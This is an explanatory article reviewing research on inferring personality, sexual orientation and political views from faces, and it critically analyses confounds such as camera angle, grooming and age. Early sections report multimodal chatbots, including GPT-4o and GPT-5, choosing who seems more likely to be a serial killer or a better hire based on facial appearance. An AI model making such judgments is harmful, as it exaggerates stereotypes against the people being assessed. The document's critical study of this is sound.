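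The researchers present this as evidence that the chatbots reproduce the structure of human impressions, but their comparison with real raters supports that claim only for valence, not for dominance. They used a coefficient of congruence, which measures how similarly two groups' ratings line up with a dimension, where 1 is a perfect match. For valence, the chatbots scored 0.97 or 0.98 against every region. For dominance, they scored between 0.65 and 0.79, and the researchers classed the match as "not similar" for every region. Dominance was also slightly associated with positive valence in the chatbots' ratings, but with negative valence in Oosterhof and Todorov's original data.

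The coefficients for the three chatbots are nearly identical, region by region, even though the chatbots' ratings related to the two dimensions in noticeably different ways. That is surprising for products of three companies and makes the exact figures hard to rely on. Another problem is that the chatbots may have been trained on the Chicago Face Database and its ratings, which have been public since 2015.

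Lehr and colleagues were more careful about whether the models might have seen the faces before. They ran thirteen experiments with four models and nearly 8,000 trials, most of them with artificial faces. Software had altered each of ten faces to show more or less of the features that people associate with competence, and likewise for trustworthiness. In each trial a model chose between two versions of one face. The researchers switched the order of the pictures and asked both for the more competent face and for the more incompetent one, so a habit of choosing the first picture could not produce the result. GPT-4o could not identify the faces or where they came from.

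When two versions of a face were six standard deviations apart on the software's scale, GPT-4o chose the one that people would call more trustworthy in 97 per cent of trials. The figure fell to 68 per cent at four standard deviations and 53 per cent, about chance, at two. A model that had only memorised a few pictures would be unlikely to show such a smooth decline. GPT-4o made similar choices for related words such as "sincere" and "selfish". When shown photographs of rhesus monkeys that people had previously judged nice or mean, it called the nice-looking monkey more trustworthy in 66 per cent of 150 trials.

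### From impressions to accusations and jobs

In their next experiments, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 69 per cent of trials, and in 91 per cent when the two faces differed most in apparent trustworthiness. The researchers had first tried a larger set of accusations and dropped those that GPT-4o refused to answer, so its safeguards worked for some questions but not for these.

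Another set of questions asked whom to appoint as president of a large Midwestern university, whose startup to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking person in 75 per cent of trials. The newer models did so more often: Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 87 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89 per cent and GPT-5 in 97 per cent. When the two faces were most similar, GPT-4o performed at chance, while GPT-5 still chose the more competent-looking one 91 per cent of the time. Better reasoning did not make the newer models more cautious about judging people by their faces, and better image recognition may have made them more sensitive to small differences.

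Lehr and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate human bias. Using earlier ratings of the same faces, they estimated that people would choose the more competent-looking face in about 63 per cent of trials, whereas GPT-4o chose it in 88 per cent. The position of a face on the competence scale explained 81 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings and under 4 per cent in people's. The researchers call these figures demonstrations, not precise comparisons. That caution is justified because the human ratings came from many people who differed in their tastes and in how generously they rated, whereas GPT-4o was in effect one rater answering repeatedly, and a single person might also look very consistent compared with a group.

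A model's consistency still matters. Human employers disagree about faces, so an applicant who makes a bad impression on one may make a good impression on another. If many employers relied on the same model, they might all reject the same applicant.

It is less clear how much a face would count in a real application. The models had to choose between two pictures with no other information, so even a faint preference could decide the answer. Given a CV, references and a work sample as well, the same model might give the face almost no weight. Lehr and colleagues repeated the competence test with ratings on a scale, which shows that the preference does not come only from the forced choice. Measuring the size of the preference would take an experiment that gives the model real evidence about each person along with the face.

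The researchers describe the models' choices as incorrect inferences, but the faces are generated, so there is no actual competence for the models to misjudge. The experiments show that a model asked for a hiring decision will use a feature that, on the evidence from human judges, provides little or no information.

### The right score for the wrong reason

A model that agrees with people about someone's personality might be responding to the same behaviour they noticed, or it might have learned that smiling faces get high scores for agreeableness. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing 27 multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text, on 1,104 clips from ChaLearn First Impressions.

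Each model rated the speaker on the Big Five, from very low to very high, explained its ratings, and then answered multiple-choice questions about particular moments in the clip. Some questions were about when the speaker's expression changed in a way that mattered to a trait, and others were about what a part of the body was doing at a given second. Kang and colleagues counted a model as prejudiced on a clip if it got most of the five ratings right but fewer than half of the questions about cues. On average, models were prejudiced by this definition on 51 per cent of the clips with mostly correct ratings.

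The rate varied widely between models. It was 88 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 11 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three best models overall, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 14.5 per cent. They were also the best at rating, so when one of them gave a correct score, its answers about the clip were usually correct too.

A rating counts as correct here if it matches the crowd workers' scores. Kang and colleagues sorted those scores into five levels, and 47.5 per cent fell in the middle one. A program that always answered "medium" would therefore have beaten eight of the 27 models. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the crowd 64 per cent of the time. Some of the correct ratings the researchers count as prejudiced may reflect neither perception nor prejudice, since a model with little information about a speaker will often be right by choosing the middle.

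Failing the cue questions is also weaker evidence of prejudice than the name suggests, because some of the questions were very hard. The models averaged 31 per cent on locating actions in the picture and 35 per cent on timing small changes of expression, where guessing would give 17 per cent. A person might hear that a speaker sounds nervous and rate her accordingly without being able to say at which second her eyebrow moved.

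The questions Kang and colleagues built may also misstate the crowd's reasons for its scores. A language model listed the behaviour in each clip, and 24 trained annotators checked the list. A second language model then used the list and the crowd's scores to write an explanation that cited the behaviour as evidence. The questions came from those explanations, and human experts reviewed them. The behaviour was real, but nobody had asked the crowd workers why they gave their scores. They may have judged the speakers on looks within a second, and the second language model would still have cited some gesture to justify the score. A model that passes every part of the test has matched the crowd's opinion and a plausible reason for holding it. To find out whether either is true of the speaker, researchers would need information about the speaker that did not come from people watching the clip.

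## Are personality questionnaires better labels than strangers' ratings?

A personality questionnaire gives a model information that does not come from anyone looking at the picture. The person answering has years of experience of how she works and treats her friends, and people who know her partly agree with her answers. In research that Kachur and colleagues cite, self-ratings correlate at 0.30 to 0.49 with ratings by close relatives or colleagues, but only at −0.01 to 0.29 with ratings by strangers. Kachur and colleagues say their questionnaires "circumvented the reliability limitations of human raters". Andrews and colleagues object that the volunteers were human raters too, since they rated themselves. That is true, and people flatter themselves, but volunteers presumably don't judge their own personalities from their faces, so strangers' stereotypes about faces are much less likely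 to get into the labels.

*Interpretation of Appearance* (Wolffhechel, Fagertun and colleagues, 2014) tested both kinds of label on the same photographs. The researchers photographed 244 students and staff of the Technical University of Denmark with the same camera, distance, lighting and white background. About twenty other participants rated each face on twelve traits, and 226 of the people pictured completed a personality questionnaire. Models built to predict the labels from the faces did fairly well on the ratings, with a correlation of up to 0.65 for how friendly the men looked, but none reached a correlation of 0.20 on the questionnaire traits.

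Rating labels look better on this comparison only because they are easier to predict. The raters had nothing but the photograph to go on, so whatever they responded to was in the photograph for the model to find. A person's questionnaire answers need not have left any trace there. (With 226 people, the researchers could also have missed a weak relation.)

### Twelve thousand volunteers

Kachur and colleagues looked for such a trace in far more people. They began with 25,202 volunteers and 77,346 pictures. They removed people whose questionnaires were incomplete, careless or random-looking, which left 18,804, and then excluded about a third of those because none of their pictures passed the image checks. The final set had 12,447 people and 31,367 pictures.

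Software removed pictures with no face or several faces, and a network trained on celebrity photographs identified volunteers who had uploaded a film star's picture. Staff then removed covered or obviously retouched faces by hand. The researchers also dropped low-resolution pictures and those with the head turned or tilted sideways by more than 30 degrees, or tipped up or down by more than 15 degrees. The remaining pictures went through the two-stage network described earlier.

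The researchers tested the model on 505 men and 740 women it had not been trained on, and averaged the predictions for each person's pictures. The correlations between these predictions and the questionnaire scores averaged only 0.243. Careless answers do not explain why they were so low, because correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability raised the highest correlation only from 0.36 to 0.39.

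Two of the four institutions on the paper are companies, Artificial Intelligence LLC (AIPictor) in Moscow and BestFitMe Ltd in London. The paper proposes commercial uses, such as recommending products, matching people for business negotiations and helping them choose partners. Other researchers have since compared an updated model's scores with graduates' pay. The company ties make outside checks more valuable, though they do not make the correlations wrong. The paper's team published the predicted and questionnaire scores for the test set, so anyone can recompute the correlations. The team did not publish the photographs because it had not asked the volunteers for permission, so nobody else can examine what the network responded to.

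### From a correlation to one person

Kachur and colleagues' figure of 58 per cent for ranking two random people on a trait comes from a formula by the psychologist William Dunlap, which Wuensch (2015) sets out in the teaching note *CL*:

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

To see why it works, take two people at random. Let x be the difference between their predicted scores and y the difference between their questionnaire scores, both in standard units. The model ranks the pair correctly when x and y are both positive or both negative. If the scores follow bell curves, then

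y = r × x + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is random variation unrelated to x. Now draw a graph with x running across and e running up. Random pairs are scattered evenly in every direction around the centre. One line through the centre marks where x is zero, and another marks where y is zero. The angle between these lines is arccos(r), and the model is wrong only for pairs that fall in the two opposite wedges between them. Those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula above.

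When r is 0, the lines are at right angles and the model is wrong half the time. When r is 0.243, arcsin(r)/π is 0.078, so the model is right 57.8 per cent of the time. For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons in Karl Pearson's data from 1896 correlated at 0.40, which gives 63 per cent. Someone who knew only which of two fathers was taller could guess whose son was taller more reliably than this model can guess which of two people is more extraverted.

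*Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) shows that the formula for comparing pairs of people also gives the chance that someone above average on one measure is above average on the other. So of every hundred people whom the model places above average on a typical trait, about 42 are below average by their own questionnaire answers.

Suppose the questionnaire has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the model places a woman one standard deviation above the average. With a correlation of 0.243, the best estimate of her score is 52.4 rather than 60, and 95 per cent of such people would score between about 33 and 71. Without the photograph, the best estimate would be 50 and the range about 30 to 70.

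The paper's error figures lead to the same conclusion. On average, the predictions missed by 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the trait and sex. Kachur and colleagues compare this with random guesses, which missed by 1.07 to 1.17. But someone who ignored the photographs and guessed the average for everybody would miss by only about 0.80. The model does worse because its scores are spread out as widely as real ones, although it has too little information to justify that spread. Pulling its scores towards the average, as in the example above, would make it about 3 per cent better than guessing the average.

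### The same person took the picture

In this kind of study, the volunteer supplies both the label and the photograph, so the same habits can shape both. Kachur and colleagues accept this and describe self-taken photographs as "complex behavioural acts". According to *For a semiotic AI* (2024), Segalin and colleagues also predicted self-reported personality from Facebook profile pictures, which people usually choose with an audience in mind.

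Conscientiousness, the trait the model predicted best, is particularly open to this problem. The researchers asked volunteers to look directly at the camera in good light, with a neutral face and no make-up. Following those instructions carefully is itself conscientious behaviour. The image checks removed the photos that broke the instructions most badly but kept those with heads turned by up to 30 degrees, so the network could still have used head angle to separate careful volunteers from careless ones.

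Kachur and colleagues describe the 128 numbers that their first network produces as features that stay constant across pictures of the same person. But the output of other face-recognition networks also contains details that change between pictures. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on the output of FaceNet, which also reduces a face to 128 numbers. On celebrity photographs, it detected glasses with 97 per cent accuracy and lipstick with 93 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Earlier researchers had also recovered the angle of the head from such numbers. The classifier detected blur with only 74 per cent accuracy, which Terhörst and colleagues class as hardly predictable, but a model needs only a weak cue to reach a correlation of 0.24.

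The correlations between traits also differed between the predicted scores and the real ones. The table gives some of these correlations for the women in Kachur and colleagues' study.

| Pair of traits | Questionnaire scores | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −0.51 | −0.77 |
| Neuroticism and openness | 0.15 | 0.51 |
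| Agreeableness and openness | 0.23 | −0.24 |

Kachur and colleagues suggest that the stronger links may reflect a biological basis for a single general factor of personality. They also say that consistent differences in picture quality could explain the links. Either way, the network seems to have relied on the same few cues for several traits.

Age could be one of those cues. Older adults tend to describe themselves as more conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic, than younger adults do. If the older women in this sample also described themselves as less open, a network that estimated little besides age would produce every pattern in the table, including the reversed sign in the last row. Kachur and colleagues report results separately for men and women but not by age, so this explanation remains untested.

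Consistent scores across photographs of one person do not rule out these explanations, because people age little between uploads and most volunteers probably used the same phone for all their pictures.

### Same camera, neutral face

Some researchers remove the volunteer's choices by taking the pictures themselves. For *Signatures of personality on dense 3D facial images* (2017), Hu, Xiong and colleagues scanned 405 men and 429 women in Shanghai with one 3D camera system. The volunteers removed make-up and glasses, pulled back their hair and kept a neutral expression. The researchers represented the shape of each face as 32,251 points and discarded colour and skin texture. They then predicted each person's questionnaire scores with a model fitted to everyone else's data.

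Their main method found three significant correlations: 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.23 for agreeableness in men, and 0.21 for extraversion in women. None would remain significant after correcting for ten tests (five traits in two sexes). But chance alone would usually produce fewer than three significant results in ten tests, so some of the correlations may be real. A second, simpler method gave the correlations below, next to those from the volunteers' own photographs.

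| Trait | Men, own photographs | Men, 3D scans | Women, own photographs | Women, 3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

With the scans, about two thirds of the average correlation remained for men but almost none for women. This would be expected if women's photographs of themselves contained more personal choices, such as styling. However, Hu and colleagues had far fewer faces to learn from and no information about skin. Their volunteers, whose average age was about 22, also varied much less in age than Kachur and colleagues' did, so a model could gain less by estimating age. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

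Even the men's results may not reflect facial structure. When Hu and colleagues exaggerated the features associated with agreeableness, the corners of the mouth turned up into what they call a "smile". Agreeable men may have smiled slightly despite being asked not to. For extraversion in men, one shape pattern they found involved a wider face and another a narrower jaw, and they warn that such features may be unreliable.

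*Facial shape and self-perceived personality traits in young adults* (Gkantidis, Tsikouriadou and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found less. The researchers took 3D photographs of 399 women and 214 men aged 21 to 35 and marked 1,021 landmarks, or matching points, on each face. Participants answered personality questionnaires on the same visit. After adjusting for age, the only significant association was between face shape and self-esteem in women, with an effect size of 0.089. The effect size for men's self-esteem was 0.056, which was indistinguishable from chance, so part of the women's figure is probably due to chance as well.

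Even if the link is real, self-esteem and the skull may not share a biological cause. *Influence of facial shape on perceived attractiveness*, another 3D study, found that face shape affected how attractive women looked to others, and that similar features were associated with how attractive the women considered themselves. Women whose faces fit current standards of beauty may have more self-esteem because of how people treat them. Gkantidis and colleagues also suggest that developmental or social factors are involved.

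### Separating the face from the photograph

A better test would use two sets of pictures of each volunteer, one taken by the volunteer and one by a researcher under standard conditions. If a model trained on the first set still predicted questionnaire scores from the second, the volunteer's camera and choice of angle could not explain its success. A failure would be harder to interpret, since networks often do badly on kinds of pictures they weren't trained on. The researchers would therefore also need to train a model on standard photographs and test it on standard photographs of other people.

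Standard photographs can contain confounds too. If one university photographs psychology students and another photographs engineers, a network could learn to tell the cameras apart and predict each group's typical personality. To prevent this, researchers could use several cameras at every site and assign volunteers to them at random. They should then test the model on photographs from a site and a camera that were not used in training. They should also keep all of one person's pictures in either the training set or the test set, as Kachur and colleagues did. Otherwise the network could recognise a volunteer from the training set and return the scores it had learned for her.

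Age and ethnicity need a separate check, because no camera can remove them. One way is to calculate how closely predictions and questionnaire scores are related among people of the same age:

r(adjusted) = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the original correlation, a is the correlation between age and the predicted score, and b is the correlation between age and the questionnaire score. If r is 0.243, a is 0.80 and b is 0.25, the adjusted correlation is 0.07, so most of the model's apparent success would come from estimating people's ages. These values of a and b are invented, but Kachur and colleagues could calculate the real ones from data they already have. For ethnicity, researchers could measure accuracy separately within each group. Kachur and colleagues' volunteers were mostly white Russian speakers and Hu and colleagues' were all Han Chinese, so neither study shows whether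 one model would work for both groups.

A simpler first step would be to run Kachur and colleagues' existing network on standard photographs of people who have already answered a Big Five questionnaire. The 140 German students whose faces Jaeger's group used would be suitable, partly because students differ little in age, if the owners of the pictures agreed. A sample of 140 is too small to detect a correlation of 0.14, but it could easily detect one of 0.34, the network's result for women's conscientiousness.

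## When a model guesses sexuality or politics, does it read the face or the photograph?

The most accurate predictions from self-report labels are of sexual orientation and political views. Neither is a character trait in the way honesty is, but researchers predict both with the same methods they use for personality. These predictions have the same problem as those in the study by Kachur and colleagues, because the person who supplied the label usually also chose the photograph.

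In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study in which software judged sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than human volunteers did. They collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website and labelled each person gay or straight by the sex of the partner they were looking for. A face-recognition network called VGGFace turned each photograph into about 4,000 numbers, and a regression learned to predict the label from those numbers.

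Each test paired one gay person with one straight person. From a single photograph of each, the model gave the gay person the higher score in 81 per cent of pairs of men and 71 per cent of pairs of women. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 per cent. Human judges were right for 61 per cent of pairs of men and 54 per cent of pairs of women.

In *Author Note*, a public reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang (2022) report that the men the model rated most likely to be gay had, on average, narrower jaws, longer noses, larger foreheads and less facial hair than the men it rated most likely to be straight. The women it rated most likely to be gay had, on average, larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women.

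Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory. Androgens, a group of hormones that includes testosterone, help make both the face and the brain more typically male before birth. According to the theory, a male fetus exposed to less androgen than usual is more likely to grow up attracted to men and to have a more feminine face, and a female fetus exposed to more is more likely to grow up attracted to women and to have a more masculine face. Their model picked out the gay man in 75 per cent of pairs from the outline of the face alone, which they argued people can't easily change by grooming.

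Their 2018 paper, as quoted in The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*, said that the results gave the theory "strong support". Their later note denies that the study was meant to explore the theory, and treats the match between the theory and the results as evidence that the classifier is valid. If something other than hormones explains the difference in the photographs, that match is weak evidence for both the theory and the classifier's validity.

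### Makeup, beards and camera angles

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the average faces differed mainly in grooming and camera angle. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them.

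Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as straight men of the same age. A shortage of hormones before birth should thin a man's beard at any age, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think fashion explains the difference among younger men.

They suspect that straight men tend to hold the camera slightly below their faces and straight women slightly above. A low camera makes the chin look bigger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, the same features Wang and Kosinski found in straight men. The network may well have detected the camera angle, since another researcher found that a classifier given only VGGFace's output could identify every face turned to the right among 576 test images.

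Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then guessed women's orientation from survey answers, without photographs. If only one of two women wore eyeshadow, they guessed that the other was the lesbian, and otherwise they tossed a coin. This was right 63 per cent of the time. With six more questions, on subjects such as hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, accuracy reached 70 per cent, almost the same as the network's 71. They gave no such figure for men, for whom the network did better. The survey shows that grooming contains enough information to explain the women's result, but not that the network used it.

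Kosinski and Wang reply that the dating pictures were not unusually revealing. Their model did about as well on Facebook profile pictures, and people judged the dating pictures no more accurately than earlier volunteers had judged laboratory portraits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answer that people choose their Facebook pictures too. In one early study, volunteers identified gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58 per cent accuracy, but only 52 per cent when friends had posted the pictures. They also cite studies in which people shown carefully controlled portraits did no better than chance, so the two sides also disagree about what the laboratory evidence shows.

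### Twenty-five coloured squares

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment for a master's degree at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from dating sites. Given one photograph of each person, the model was right on 68 per cent of pairs of men and 77 per cent of pairs of women, whereas Wang and Kosinski had found men easier to classify.

Leuner also trained a model on only the positions of 83 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes. It reached 62 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women. In Wang and Kosinski's study, the outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other feature, but in Leuner's it was among the least useful and the eyes were the best. If hormones had shaped the jaw, the outline should have predicted orientation well in both studies.

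Leuner then blurred each photograph into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which left no nose, jaw or expression visible. A model trained on these grids scored 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women. It did as well as the model given only the shape of the face.

The patches contain information about skin tone, lighting and background. Leuner did not restrict the sample by race or country, so part of the result may come from differences in ethnicity between the gay and straight groups. The choice of websites may also have affected the result. Leuner's first site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. These two sites supplied about nine in ten of the downloaded photographs of gay users and none of those of straight users. The model could have learned to tell the websites apart if they processed pictures differently or attracted members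 from different places.

Some suspected cues mattered little. When Leuner balanced the sample so that half the gay men and half the straight men had facial hair, the model was still right on about 67 per cent of pairs, and balancing glasses gave the same figure. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation, with a correlation of at most 0.16, but Leuner had already excluded pictures in which the head tipped up or down by more than ten degrees, which narrowed the test.

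In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study, gradually covered the dating pictures until only a thin border of background was left. The border alone predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue in the picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. In a doctoral dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Wang lists shortcut learning among the reasons AI tools are weaker than people imagine.

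Kosinski and Wang count both studies as successful replications, and both did confirm that software can predict sexual orientation from dating photographs. But both studies also showed that a model can do this to some extent without a recognisable face, which makes the prenatal hormone explanation harder to defend. Neither study shows how much of the original 81 per cent came from cues that don't depend on a recognisable face.

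An anonymous reanalysis has also challenged the original figures. The statistician Andrew Gelman published it on his blog as *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, but did not check the work. The analysts shuffled the order of the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared, applied the published procedure for selecting pictures, and found that the model was right on fewer than 57 per cent of pairs. Wang and Kosinski had removed some variables and added a little random noise before sharing the data, to protect people's privacy, although they expected this to change the results only slightly. The reanalysis is a reason to treat the 81 per cent with caution, but it does not affect Leuner's result, which came from different photographs.

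### From a pair to a crowd

A test on pairs is easier than the task a government or an employer would face, because the tester knows that exactly one of the two people is gay. In a crowd, most people are straight and nobody knows how many are gay.

Kosinski and Wang assume that 7 per cent of men are gay, which is 70 in a group of 1,000. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of the same width, the centres of the curves must be about 1.24 standard deviations apart for the model to be right on 81 per cent of pairs of one gay and one straight man. A cut-off halfway between the centres puts 73 per cent of each group on the correct side. The model would then flag 51 of the 70 gay men and 248 of the 930 straight men, so about five out of six of the men it flagged would be straight.

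Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the general rule:

share of flagged people who are gay = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b))

If 4 per cent of a population is gay, and a model correctly classifies 90 per cent of gay people and 90 per cent of straight people, only 27 per cent of the people it flags as gay are gay. Even a model that identified every gay person would have to classify roughly 96 per cent of straight people correctly before most of those it flagged were gay.

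Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but point out that whoever runs the software can raise the cut-off. They simulated the same crowd of 1,000 men, using five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. Of the top 30, 23 were gay, and of the top ten, nine were. A model that is wrong about most of the people it flags at one cut-off can therefore still endanger gay men at a higher one.

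That simulation assumes that the men in the crowd look like the men on the dating site, which Gelman and colleagues doubt. "Gaydar" originally meant gay people's ability to recognise one another by signals that outsiders missed, and the people on the dating site wanted others to know their orientation. Some of the men in the Facebook test were included because they had liked pages such as "I love being gay". A man who hides his orientation has reason to leave such signals out of his pictures, so the model's accuracy on openly gay men is a poor guide to its accuracy on him. Gelman and colleagues also object to sorting everyone into two groups, and suggest at least adding a third category for uncertain cases.

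### A million political faces

The problem of rare groups affects predictions of political views less, since liberals and conservatives are both common. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A face-recognition network turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a regression used them to separate self-described liberals from self-described conservatives.

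Older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative, and age, sex and ethnicity are visible in a photograph. Kosinski therefore measured accuracy again, using only pairs of people who matched on all three.

| Sample | All pairs | Pairs matched on age, sex and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Dating website, United States | 72% | 68% |
| Dating website, Canada | 71% | 68% |
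| Dating website, United Kingdom | 70% | 65% |
| Facebook, United States | 73% | 71% |

For comparison, people shown one liberal and one conservative face correctly tell which is which about 55 per cent of the time. A model based on a 100-question personality test reached 66 per cent among the Facebook users.

The matching was fairly crude. Software estimated each person's age and ethnicity from the picture. Its age estimates correlated with real ages at only 0.65, and it had just four ethnic categories: white, Black, East Asian and Indian. Accuracy was still 71 per cent in a smaller Facebook sample where Kosinski used people's stated ages and a research assistant's judgement of ethnicity, so errors in the software are probably not the main explanation for the model's accuracy. But the matching doesn't control for income, religion or region, any of which could affect people's clothes, makeup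 and cameras.

Kosinski also found that liberals in the Facebook pictures faced the camera more directly, and looked surprised more often and disgusted less often. Predictions from head angle alone were right for 58 per cent of pairs, and those from expression alone for 57 per cent. Predictions from all the cues together, including glasses and facial hair, were right for 59 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the network. Kosinski concedes that passing features like these, if measured better, might still account for the whole result.

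Kosinski's choice of people also made the task easier. He left out about half of the dating site's users, those who had described themselves as centrist, chosen some other label or said they did not know. On Facebook he kept only people whose profile and answers to two questions about voting all indicated the same political orientation. If used on random members of the public, the model would often have to classify people who are neither liberal nor conservative.

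### Shirt collars in Denmark

A tightly cropped portrait can still show more than a face, such as clothing. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) studied about 3,300 candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections, labelling each by whether their party was on the left or the right. Danish left-wing parties use red and right-wing parties use blue, so the researchers turned the pictures grey to stop the network from using the colour of a tie. They also left out 118 candidates who did not appear to be of European origin, because these candidates stood mostly for left-wing parties.

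They then made heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. In men's pictures, the network was using shirt collars. It sorted 65 per cent of the men correctly with the collars visible, and 61 per cent after the researchers cropped the pictures again. It also sorted 61 per cent of the women correctly, and their pictures did not have this problem. These figures are for single photographs rather than pairs. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, Kosinski's 72 per cent on pairs corresponds to about 66 per cent on single photographs.

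The researchers tested the same networks on members of the Danish parliament and got an accuracy of 61 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men. Candidates rated as more right-wing were more likely to be smiling, with a correlation of 0.17 in men and 0.15 in women, and women rated as more right-wing were also slightly more attractive by a computer's estimate. The facial width-to-height ratio was unrelated to the ratings. Candidates pick their pictures to win votes, and parties may differ in which pictures they think will do that. Local parties may also send all their candidates to the same photographer, which would give a network another way to recognise a party.

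### Black T-shirts and face wipes

*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2023) standardised the photographs much more strictly. It studied 591 people at a private American university, with an average age of 22. Each participant wore a black T-shirt, took off all jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their face until a fresh wipe picked up no makeup. Assistants pulled everyone's hair back. The participants sat upright at a fixed distance from the same camera, breathed in, and relaxed their faces as they breathed out. They had also answered five questions about how they voted and how liberal they were.

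Kosinski and colleagues removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity from the answers, then used the photographs to predict what was left. They predicted each person's result with a model fitted to everybody else. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.22, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variance. The typical error was 2.4 per cent smaller than if they had guessed the average for everyone. The corresponding correlation for Kosinski's profile pictures was 0.38. Standardising the pictures may explain part of that difference, but the researchers also trained on about a two-thousandth as many faces.

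This result is the best evidence in this field that a model can detect something in the face itself. Clothes, beards, lipstick, hairstyles, lighting and the choice of camera cannot explain it. The researchers also tested whether remaining traces of expression, skin colour or eye colour predicted political views, and none did.

Other differences could survive the preparation. Face wipes do not undo plucked eyebrows, for example, and people who shape their eyebrows may differ politically from people who don't. The model drew mainly on the eyebrows and eyes, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. The researchers measured ethnicity only by whether three assistants all considered a person white, although the model did about as well when they analysed the 436 people who met that test separately. Within that group, conservatives had slightly larger lower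 faces. Face size below the eyes predicted political views at 0.11 by itself, but adding it to the model's predictions did not improve them.

Kosinski and colleagues also report that people could do the task as well as the software, with a correlation of 0.21, but their data support this only weakly. They paid online workers to judge the same faces. A single worker's judgements were unrelated to the real answers, with a correlation of 0.02. The 0.21 is the highest of fifteen correlations, each calculated by averaging a different number of workers' ratings, and it comes from the 145 faces that had at least eleven ratings. With thirteen ratings and 59 faces, the correlation was 0.02 again. The workers also seem to have answered carelessly, since those who said that a person voted for liberals were slightly more likely to say that the same person voted for conservatives.

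The researchers then applied their model, without retraining it, to official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The scores correlated with party at 0.13 overall, ranging from 0.08 in the United Kingdom to 0.15 in the other two countries. If the two sides were equal in number, a correlation of 0.13 would mean that the model picks the conservative out of a mixed pair about 57 per cent of the time. A model that had learned only the quirks of one university's students would probably not work on smiling politicians of all ages, so the result supports a real link. The link is weak, though, and voters may have helped create it, since people on the right may prefer candidates who look a certain way.

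A real link would not have to be innate. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that diet, smoking and sun exposure could contribute, as well as genes and other people's reactions to a face. They expect the link to be stronger in older people, whose habits have had longer to affect their faces. An experiment with older volunteers under the same conditions could test this.

### Whether to publish

Kosinski says his purpose is to warn people. In their note, Kosinski and Wang write that they were "terrified" by their results and considered not publishing them. They used only free software and standard methods, and argue that companies and governments already knew what such software could do while the people at risk did not. They cite an earlier success as a reason to speak out. A few weeks after Kosinski published a 2013 paper on how much a person's Facebook "likes" reveal, Facebook stopped showing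 likes to everyone by default.

Todorov calls the implications of this kind of face reading "morally abhorrent". According to Leuner, Todorov argues that discussing the possibility could encourage repressive governments to try it, even if the software does not work. Leuner still favors publishing, arguing that automated systems can examine far more people than human observers can, and that people need to know how to protect themselves. Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts could carry the death penalty.

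Whether the model uses the face or the photograph matters less for privacy than for the science. Kosinski points out that a model still exposes someone if it infers their traits from the angle of their head, and that few people know which of their habits reveal those traits. Dawei Wang found that blurring or masking a picture did not reliably hide the information, and concludes that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people. The European Union has since banned most systems that use faces or other biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation or political opinions.

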